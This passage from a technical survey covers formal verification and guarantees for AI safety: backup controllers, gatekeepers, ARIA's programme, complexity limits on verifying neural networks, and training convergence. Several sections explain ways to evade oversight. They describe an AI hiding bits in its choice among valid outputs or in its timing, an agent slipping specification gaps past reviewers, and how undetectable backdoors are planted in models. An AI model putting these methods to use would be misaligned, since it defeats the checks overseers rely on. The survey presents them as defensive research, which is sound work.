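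Four seconds may sound too short to be useful. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design, the black-box simplex architecture, that works with such short proofs by adding a simple backup controller. In the grid, the backup could supply 50 extra megawatts for every hertz below 50 and cut the same amount for every hertz above. If the frequency is now a distance x from 50, its distance one second later is at most

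0.5x + 0.1

If the frequency is in the permitted band, where x is at most 0.5, the next distance is at most 0.35. This proves that the backup keeps the frequency in the band forever, as long as the world model is right.

The AI controller therefore only has to keep the grid in a state from which the backup can take over. Every few seconds it proposes a new schedule, and if the verifier can't approve it, the backup takes control. The AI controller could run the grid for years with no proof covering more than the next few seconds of its behaviour.

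Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposes requiring the AI system to supply a proof with each solution. A "gatekeeper" program would then only have to check the proofs. It would not have to find them, which no program can do in every case.

### What the guarantee depends on

Suppose a power station fails and the grid loses 30 megawatts. With 5 extra megawatts scheduled, the frequency falls from 49.7 to 49.45 hertz within a second, which is outside the permitted band. The proof was valid, but it relied on a model that wrongly assumed imbalances would never exceed 10 megawatts.

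Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a runtime monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions. Here the monitor would detect the problem at once, because the model predicted a frequency of at least 49.65 after one second. But the backup could not bring the frequency back into the band. Its proof assumed the same 10-megawatt limit, and with 30 megawatts missing, the frequency would settle at 49.4. For this reason, they want the backup's world model to make weaker assumptions than the main one.

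They also give a formula for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the grid model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each second, the property holds for a day (86,400 seconds) with probability at least about 92%. Over a year, the guaranteed probability is close to zero. Guaranteeing 99.9% for a year would require an ε of about three in 100 billion, and the evidence for that figure would have to come from outside the proof.

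The specification can also be wrong. A controller that can disconnect customers could raise the frequency by cutting off a hospital, and a specification that mentions only frequency would permit this. The designers could add a rule about hospitals, but only if they foresaw the problem. For vaguer ideas such as harm, they might use a measurable proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match people's judgements in normal conditions but stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

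The guarantee also assumes that the frequency meter works, that the hardware runs the software correctly, and that the AI system can affect the grid only through the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### Can the world be modelled well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues that any such proof applies only to a simplified picture of the world. Ammann's reply quotes his example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had a formal guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the lander would touch down safely or that no transistor would fail. Dickson adds that a model would need very complete data about the starting conditions.

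Ammann replies that a model can be vague and still be correct. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. Formal methods researchers call a model a sound overapproximation if it allows everything that can happen, and perhaps more. The grid model needs to predict only how far total demand can move, not who will switch on a kettle.

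Ammann gives a harder example from biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann would instead compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if none of its proteins could help it enter a cell. Ammann acknowledges that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Even if it worked, it would cover only infection, so a DNA sequence that encodes a toxin would need a separate check.

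Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, answered in a comment that it is "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. The difficulty is that a model must cover what could actually happen while staying narrow enough for some action to pass verification. In the grid example, the engineers might widen the limit on d from 10 to 60 megawatts to cover power station failures. The range of possible frequencies after one second would then be 1.2 hertz wide, but the permitted band is only 1 hertz wide, so the verifier would reject every schedule.

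Engineers can look to physics and past records for such a model of an electricity grid, but nobody has one for how a person will react to a conversation. Another commenter asked how to produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The only suggestion in the discussion was to limit how many bits of information the AI system may send to people, and the person who made it admitted that nobody knows a safe number. Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots.

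### Has the difficulty only moved?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said of the three-part design that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Its advocates still have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

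One proposal he criticized, from Max Tegmark and Omohundro, would require formal proofs of safety for DNA synthesis machines. Hatfield-Dodds said that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe, and the machine would be proven to make only those. This usefully moves the difficulty from the machine to the board, because the board can take its time over each sequence, and a hostile AI system can't use persuasion to get an unlisted sequence from the machine. The drawback is that researchers who need a new sequence must wait for approval.

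Moving the difficulty helps if it moves to something easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, where the rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing well, so a model of the rules is easier to check than a network that plays like a grandmaster. They say that only experience can show which other fields are like this. In mathematics, almost all the difficulty moves to the theorem's statement, which people can usually read.

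Ammann also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. The grid's 10-megawatt limit is the kind of assumption that Hatfield-Dodds would use threat modelling to question. Somebody still has to find out whether the limit is right, because the proof only shows what follows from it.

A capable AI system could also hide something harmful in an output that passes the check. If 1,024 different schedules meet the specification, the system's choice among them can carry ten bits of hidden information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where this is too strict, designers could limit the number of acceptable solutions. A commenter pointed out that the system's response time could also carry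 information.

### What is a weaker guarantee worth?

Dickson would accept formal models as a source of rough estimates. He objects to advocates promising failure rates of 0%, and he expects any real guarantee to cover only short periods.

Ammann calls this a false choice, because there are guarantees between certainty and a rough estimate. A proof might establish that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that the chance of a subsystem exceeding 15°C is at most 1%. A weaker guarantee is only that an estimate of the risk would approach the right value if the computer ran long enough. Ammann acknowledges that the estimate on any given day could still miss a whole type of failure. Ammann's answer on short periods is the backup controller.

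Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The power station failure is a reason to want both a proof and a monitor, since the proof covers only what the model allows and the monitor detects when reality departs from the model. Hatfield-Dodds's remark is a better argument against the name "guaranteed safe" than against using both. Another commenter, who works on the approach, agreed that the name is a misnomer for one layer of protection among several.

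Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann openly limits the approach to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but argues that the benefits of many narrow applications would add up. For instance, protecting power and water systems would limit the damage a rogue AI could do.

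Omohundro goes further, claiming that an AI system that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. This is hard to reconcile with Ammann's view that formal safety specifications for natural language seem out of reach. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software where it works, but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, which would still need other safety methods. He called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

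### How ARIA changed its programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had set out to produce such demonstrations. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began under Dalrymple in 2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. According to Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, from May 2026, ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

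The original plan had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025, shortly before the application deadline, and moved its £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the skills ARIA had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway.

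ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. According to the thesis, the programme changed direction because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to ARIA's programme page, the original plan had also allowed for the possibility that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which has since been ruled out. A gatekeeper offers no protection against a model that someone else runs without one, so ARIA now focuses on making society more resilient to attack.

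Neither reason was a failure of the mathematics. But the programme's main demonstrations will now involve software, for which exact specifications are easier to write, and most work on the physical systems that Dickson doubted will be postponed. ARIA is letting its existing projects on physical systems finish, and Ammann hopes to return to the field as the tools improve.

Formal methods have already worked in cybersecurity. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Such proofs used to take a lot of human work, which ARIA hopes AI can now do. It is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose targets include software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple also proposed a verified firewall for connections between critical systems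 such as power grids. He noted that it is harder for an AI system to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests.

Ammann writes in the thesis that an ordinary proof of stability may be infeasible for neural controllers of power grids, and suggests neural certificates instead. A certificate is a mathematical function whose existence implies the property to be proved, like the inequality for the backup controller above. Nobody can write one by hand for complicated systems, but a network can learn one, and a small trusted program can then check it.

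Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people find gaps in a specification, for instance by showing them unexpected cases it permits. The AI agents would help write the specifications as well as the proofs, and Ammann lists how far to rely on the agents as an open question. An agent can't get an invalid proof past a sound checker, but it could propose a specification with a gap that the human reviewers miss.

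## The view that no general guarantee is possible

Each guarantee described so far covers a particular network, architecture, output or model of the world. Some researchers argue that guarantees can't be made much more general, because a general method for certifying AI systems would have to solve problems that take computers too long or that no program can solve.

### Turning a logic problem into a network

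In the problem called 3-SAT, a computer receives a logical formula and must determine whether any choice of true and false values satisfies it. The formula is a list of clauses, each joining three terms with "or", such as

x₁ or x₂ or not x₃

Each variable is either true (1) or false (0), and every clause has to be true at once. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

*Reluplex* (2017) shows how to turn any such formula into a neural network. The clause above needs only one ReLU neuron:

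y = 1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

The clause is false only when x₁ and x₂ are 0 and x₃ is 1. The neuron's input is then 1, so y is 0. In the other seven cases the input is zero or negative, so y is exactly 1, however many of the three terms are true.

A formula with 400 clauses needs 400 such neurons, and the last layer adds up their outputs. The total reaches 400 only if every clause is true. Any counterexample a verifier finds to the claim that the total always stays below 400 is therefore a solution to the formula, and a proof of the claim shows that no solution exists.

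This works only if each input is exactly 0 or 1, but a verifier normally allows every number in between. An input of x = 0.5 would satisfy both "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x", which no true-or-false value can do. The network therefore needs a further output for each variable,

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A counterexample counts only if all these outputs are 0. (*Reluplex* has a different formula for this step. As printed, it also accepts 0.5, but the mistake is easy to repair and the theorem stands.)

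A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and a computer can quickly rewrite any problem in NP as a 3-SAT formula. The construction above shows that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete too. A verifier that always gave the right answer quickly could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. NP would then equal P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, but most researchers believe that the two classes differ.

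### Simple networks are hard too

Verification is difficult because of ReLU's nonlinearity. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that without it, verification reduces to linear programming, for which fast methods exist. But *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves the same for networks in which each ReLU neuron receives only one input.

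Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that these networks remain hard to verify when a little random noise is added to their weights, so the hardness doesn't depend on exact weight values. His construction turns a formula with 6,000 clauses into a network whose highest output is 2,000 if the formula has a solution, and at most 1,800 if every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), so deciding whether the output can exceed 1,900 is also hard.

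Adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight would almost never change the verifier's answer, because the noise would have to move the highest output by about 100, which has a probability below e⁻⁷⁵⁰. A verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers think no such algorithm exists.

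### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not determine how slow verification has to be, so researchers estimated this using a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double this minimum.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, applied this assumption to networks with few inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear formula in each one, so a verifier can check the regions one at a time. A network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons can have about 500,000 regions with two inputs and about 8 trillion with five. Froese and colleagues proved that, under the ETH, no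 method is essentially faster than checking every region.

In October 2026, OpenAI proved that the ETH is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new 3-SAT algorithm as roughly 2 to the power of a constant times

n log log n / √(log n)

This exponent grows slightly more slowly than cn for any c. Anthropic refuted the hypothesis separately. According to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies formalised their results in Lean.

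The theorem of Froese and colleagues is still valid as an "if … then" statement, but its premise is false, so it no longer gives any reason to think brute force is the best method. The conclusion could still be true, as noted in Computational Complexity, so a much faster method may or may not exist. Froese and colleagues also proved that these problems are NP-hard, and those proofs don't use the ETH.

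In practice, verifiers gain nothing from the new algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version with the best bound tries every combination, and so saves no time, unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula of that size.

Even a practical 3-SAT algorithm of this kind might not help verify networks. The *Reluplex* construction turns formulas into networks, but a verifier would need to turn networks into formulas without adding too many variables. According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm doesn't speed up other famous NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into formulas adds too many variables. Translating networks would probably cause the same problem, because each number in the computation takes many true-or-false variables to represent.

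The refutation of the ETH leaves P versus NP open and does not affect the NP-completeness of verification, but it does bear on how much to trust unproven beliefs such as P ≠ NP. Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes notes he wrote two years earlier, which give two reasons for believing that P and NP differ: many people had tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, and such an algorithm would solve every problem in NP at once. For the ETH he had only the first reason, and wished for something like the second. The second reason still supports the belief that P and NP differ, but years of failed attempts now look like weaker evidence than they did. Gasarch suggests replacing the ETH with a weaker assumption, for instance that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power nᶜ steps.

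### Rice's theorem

Given enough time, a computer can solve any NP-complete problem. For some questions about programs, no amount of time is enough. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers every property that meets two conditions:

- It depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and not on how the program is written.
- Some programs have it and others lack it.

The theorem states that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

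Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints a dangerous instruction. For any program P that prints nothing, we can write a new program that runs P and then prints a dangerous instruction if P finishes. The new program is safe exactly when P runs forever, so the checker could determine whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every such program, so no such checker can exist.

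Agarwal applies the theorem to AI. Some versions of the transformer can run any program if they have unlimited room to write down intermediate steps. Alignment meets both of the theorem's conditions, because it depends on a system's outputs and only some systems are aligned. Therefore, no procedure can determine for every such system whether it is aligned.

Agarwal accepts that the theorem doesn't apply to deployed language models, whose context windows and numerical precision are limited. A model that reads at most 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Because that number is finite, someone could in principle run the model on every input, but this is infeasible in practice, and NP-completeness is the relevant limit for these models. An AI agent that keeps notes in files and runs its own programs comes closer to meeting the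 theorem's requirement, though every real computer has finite memory.

### The trilemma

In March 2026, Agarwal combined these results into a trilemma. A certification procedure examines a system and returns "aligned" or "unaligned". It is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time, which is the meaning of "quickly" above. Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three properties when alignment means behaving correctly over an open-ended set of inputs. Any two are possible:

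- *Sound and complete.* An exact verifier such as Reluplex gives the right answer for networks and specifications of a suitable kind, but it may take exponential time.
- *Sound and tractable.* Bound propagation can quickly prove a property over a limited region of inputs, but it leaves many well-behaved systems without a certificate for all inputs.
- *Complete and tractable.* A procedure that approves everything is fast and never rejects an aligned system.

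Agarwal places current alignment evaluations in the last group because they score systems on a proxy that a misaligned system could also satisfy. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts this figure as a measurement on OpenAI's own test set, but it does not guarantee anything about the model's behavior on other inputs. Agarwal would like anyone making a safety claim to state which of the three properties they give up and which inputs the claim covers.

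The argument has two parts. The first is that sound and complete procedures can't be tractable, because verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Agarwal states this for every non-trivial property, which is too broad for ordinary networks. For example, whether a network's output is positive for one particular input is a non-trivial property, but it can be checked by running the network once. The hardness proofs cover properties such as "the output never exceeds this limit anywhere in this region", and a useful definition of alignment would presumably be at least that demanding.

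The second part is that sound and tractable procedures can't be complete, because they can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 if its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers. Suppose a tester tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Both systems output 1 every time, so a sound tester has to reject both, even though the one with the threshold of 0.04 is aligned. More tests narrow the gaps between tested inputs but never remove them.

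However, this proof assumes that the verifier can run the system but not look inside it. A verifier that reads the single weight θ can settle the question immediately, and the verifiers described earlier do read the weights. Agarwal claims that the second barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, but that is true only of a verifier limited to testing.

Agarwal's experiment, which uses interval bound propagation on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, doesn't close this gap. The method proved the desired property for regions covering up to 49% of the intended area, but failed at 64% and above. This shows that interval bounds are loose. A complete verifier could check this network by brute force, because 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. The trilemma therefore depends on its first part and so, for ordinary networks, on P and NP being different.

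### What the limits leave possible

A procedure that is slow in the worst case may still be fast on the networks people care about. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce a network that encodes a difficult logic problem. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports that a verifier that can take exponential time in the worst case produced a complete proof of a property of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. The best tools also settled most of the problems in the 2026 competition. Soltanalian states that his theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. However, no theorem shows that they are easy to verify, and the successes so far involve networks much smaller than a large language model.

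A designer can also avoid the hard cases. In reply to arguments from undecidability, Omohundro argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. For example, a company that wants only programs that are certain to stop could accept only those built from simple steps and loops with a fixed number of repetitions. Checking this is quick, and every accepted program stops. The company will reject many programs that would also have stopped, but it can ask the programmers to rewrite them.

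In Agarwal's terms, Omohundro gives up completeness, which may be a small loss for a designer. The monotone networks and the compiled check-digit network described earlier are verifiable because their designs are restricted. The loss is much larger if restricted designs can't match the abilities of ordinary trained networks, and nobody has yet built a verifiable system with the abilities of a large language model.

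A critic of Omohundro's approach raised a different problem. A programmer can design a program whose own behaviour is easy to verify, for instance one that never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of ordinary requests. That proof would need a specification of everything the program might affect, which restricting the program's design doesn't provide.

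Omohundro's gatekeeper doesn't have to search for a proof, because the AI system must supply one, but a proof short enough to check must still exist. Some true properties of ReLU networks have no proof of polynomial length unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt. A designer would have to avoid those networks too.

The limits on verification also don't contradict a theorem about one way of training. Bengio and colleagues' bound on dangerous Predictors doesn't require a program that can judge every network, but it does depend on knowing that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with a similar loss. Anyone who tried to establish this by inspecting individual networks would face the difficulties described here.

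### Hidden behaviour that efficient tests cannot find

The hard cases matter more if someone creates one on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network to assess loan applications. The network does well in the bank's tests, but the company has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by altering a few details.

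Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about such backdoors. The first applies to any classifier that the bank can run but whose weights it cannot inspect. No efficient test can find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ. The proof assumes that there are digital signatures that nobody can forge without a secret key.

In the second result, the bank can't detect the backdoor even with the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of network that rely heavily on random numbers chosen at the start of training. They assume that computers cannot efficiently solve certain problems about finding a faint pattern in random-looking data. One of these, Continuous Learning With Errors, is related to the lattice problems used in cryptography.

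This limits verification. Suppose an honest trainer produces networks that are robust to small changes, and a dishonest one produces networks with a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A fast and sound verifier cannot certify the backdoored networks, since they are not robust. If it regularly certified the honestly trained ones, it would be an efficient test that tells the two apart, which contradicts the theorem. It therefore must also fail to certify nearly all the honestly trained networks.

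Goldwasser and colleagues extend this argument to all robust training methods, including future ones. The extension holds if the verifier can only run the network, but a verifier that reads the weights can sometimes do better. For the Lipschitz networks described earlier, a verifier can quickly prove that no change to the input below a certain size alters the answer. A network that passes this check can't contain a backdoor triggered by smaller changes.

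The assumptions behind these theorems are unproven, and all of them would be false if P equalled NP. The October algorithm for 3-SAT does not refute them, because cryptography requires only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and the algorithm is far slower than polynomial time. But the ETH was also a widely believed hardness assumption. If one of the cryptographic assumptions failed, the corresponding theorem would lose its support, although backdoors might still be difficult to find in practice.

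Customers have some defences that don't involve detecting the backdoor. In the second result, the dishonest company interferes only with the random numbers, so the bank could supply those itself and demand proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure. This wouldn't work if the company also designs the procedure. A little extra training by the bank may not help either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that the first kind of backdoor can survive it.

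*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the first result needs only one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). It also notes that other researchers have since extended the second result to more networks, including some language models, under stronger assumptions.

By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of the training examples. If a network can learn from those examples when to misbehave, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the network. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret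 rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour. Investigators may be able to collect some after an attack, but nobody would start with any if a network learned to deceive people without anyone intending it.

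## Whether training reaches the minimum the theorem describes

A theorem about an objective's minimiser applies to a trained network only if training reaches that minimiser. For example, Bengio and colleagues require the posterior to be the only minimum of J, but a network whose training stops elsewhere does not compute the posterior. Strong convexity ensured that training would reach the minimum for the forecaster with one weight, but neural networks need a substitute.

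### When a small slope means a small gap

The simplest network with this problem has two weights in a row. It multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂. With a single training example, whose input and correct output are both 1, the squared error is

J(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)²

J has a minimum of 0, which it reaches whenever w₁w₂ = 1, for instance at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The origin is halfway between these two points, and J = 1 there. A convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both endpoints, so J is not convex.

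The slopes with respect to the two weights are 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ and 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₁. Their squares add up to 4(w₁² + w₂²)J, so

J = ‖∇J‖² / (4(w₁² + w₂²))

where ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient. If an engineer knows that w₁² + w₂² is at least 1, a gradient of length 0.2 proves that J is at most 0.01, the same bound as for the forecaster. Near the origin this fails. At (0.01, 0.01) the gradient has a length of only 0.028, but J is 0.9998. At the origin itself the slope is zero and J = 1.

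Gradient descent started at (0.5, −0.5) with a step size of 0.1 moves to (0.375, −0.375), then to about (0.29, −0.29), and converges to the origin. A random starting point almost never lies on this path, but training that passes close to the origin can appear to have converged before it has.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition describes the regions where a small slope can be trusted. J satisfies it in a region, with a constant μ above zero, if at every point there

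½‖∇J‖² ≥ μ(J − J*)

Dividing by μ gives the same limit on the gap as strong convexity did. In the example, μ = 2 works wherever w₁² + w₂² is at least 1, and no μ works in a region that contains the origin. Wherever the condition holds, any point with zero slope is a global minimum.

Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, trace the condition to a 1963 result by Polyak. The condition requires ‖∇J‖²/2 to be at least μ times the gap between the loss J and its minimum, for some μ > 0. If it holds everywhere, gradient descent closes at least a fixed fraction of that gap at every step, even if the loss isn't convex. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, a step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L), which is at least μ/L of the gap.

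Flat regions slow training more as depth increases. Yeganegi and colleagues study a chain of K weights whose product should equal 1, all starting at the same small value. If the weights start at 0.1 and training follows the slope continuously, they take at least 5 units of time to double in a chain of three and at least 12 million in a chain of ten. During that time the loss would stay close to its starting value, so the loss curve would look flat even though the minimum is zero.

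### Very wide networks

In the two-weight network, w₁² + w₂² measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights. For a network with n training outputs, the counterpart is an n × n matrix called the tangent kernel. Its smallest eigenvalue is zero if some pattern of errors can't be reduced by any small change in the weights. For example, suppose changing any weight moves two outputs by the same amount in the same direction, and one output is too high by 1 while the other is too low by 1. Any small change that reduces one error then increases the other by the same amount.

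In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) prove that this eigenvalue stays above zero near the random starting point if the layers are wide enough. The amount the kernel changes as the weights move is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so the kernel of a network 100 times as wide changes a tenth as much. For a sufficiently wide network, the PL condition then holds throughout a ball around the starting point large enough to contain a setting of the weights with zero loss, and gradient descent converges to such a setting.

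The theorem requires more weights than training outputs. With fewer, the smallest eigenvalue is zero everywhere. A language model with 10 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion words has a thousand words to predict for every weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models may have no setting of the weights that fits all their data. They propose a weaker condition for these models, which requires the inequality to hold only while the loss is above some threshold, and they conjecture that many large systems meet this condition until training stops.

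The weights of such a wide network also hardly move during training. Akiyama (2025), in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima*, points out that the network then behaves much like a kernel method, a simpler model with fixed features, and that deep learning often outperforms such models. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) shows that a little extra width isn't enough to guarantee the PL condition. In shallow ReLU networks with more neurons than the network that generated their data, the condition fails even in small neighbourhoods of the global minima where the loss is differentiable.

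Proofs also exist for one-layer transformers. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a PL inequality for one such transformer on a synthetic task. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) proves that the loss of another falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of training steps.

For larger networks, researchers often assume the PL condition. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) analyses an optimiser under a version that treats each layer separately, citing Liu and colleagues' work on very wide networks as the reason to expect this version to hold. The number of steps in its theorem depends on μ, which nobody knows for a large model.

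*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that, with high probability, common optimisers such as Adam do not converge to a global minimum when training deep ReLU networks. This doesn't contradict the theorem about very wide networks, which has different assumptions. The result also doesn't establish how far above the minimum training ends. A network that ended 0.0001 above it would have failed to converge, but for most purposes the difference would not matter.

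### Convex problems behind shallow networks

For some networks, mathematicians can replace the non-convex training problem with a convex one that has the same minimum. Pilanci and Ergen did this in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020) for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with a standard penalty on large weights.

Each hidden neuron is on for some training examples and off for others. Suppose the inputs are −1, 1 and 2, and a neuron computes ReLU(vx). The neuron is on for 1 and 2 if v is positive, and only for −1 if v is negative. Within either pattern, its outputs on the training data are linear in v. Pilanci and Ergen list every possible pattern and give each one its own weights, using linear inequalities to ensure that the weights produce that pattern. The network's output on the training data is then linear in the weights, which makes the problem convex. With n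 training examples, n + 1 hidden neurons are enough for the convex problem to have the same minimum as the original training problem.

For a narrower network, the convex minimum is at or below the lowest loss the network can reach. *The Adaptive Solution of High-Frequency Helmholtz Equations via Multi-Grade Deep Learning* (2026) proves this for networks trained in stages. An engineer can use this lower bound to certify how close a trained network is to its lowest possible loss. If training ends at a loss of 0.52 and the convex minimum is 0.50, the network's loss is at most 0.02 above the lowest it can reach, whatever method found the weights.

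*The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for checking whether such a network is at a global minimum. It also shows that the points where stochastic gradient descent comes to rest are global minima of a smaller convex problem, which includes only some of the on-off patterns. Training may therefore get stuck at a network that is the best possible with the patterns it has but worse than a network with a pattern it lacks.

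The main obstacle is the number of patterns, which grows rapidly with the number of features. A thousand examples allow about 2,000 patterns with two features, about a million with three, and about 5 × 10²¹ with ten. A 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph has 3,072 features.

In practice, researchers sample the patterns. According to *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026), Kim and Pilanci proved in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) that a simplified problem with randomly sampled patterns comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. This does not guarantee a small gap, since if the factor were 3 and the minimum 0.5, the result could be as high as 1.5.

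*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses a sampled version to learn from people's preferences between answers. Its convex theory covers a network with one hidden layer, so it would not show that a whole language model had reached its minimum.

Researchers have extended the exact method to other designs, including some transformers and, in *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020), image networks with two or three layers. The number of patterns grows very rapidly with depth. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) avoids listing them and gives an exact convex form for networks of any depth whose weights take only a limited set of values. This convex problem is still hard to solve, because its solution must belong to a set of matrices for which membership is hard to check.

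For deep networks without activation functions, *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) also gives an exact convex form, but notes that an established regression method already solves the problem directly. Even a convex problem can be too large or complicated to solve.

### Training one layer at a time

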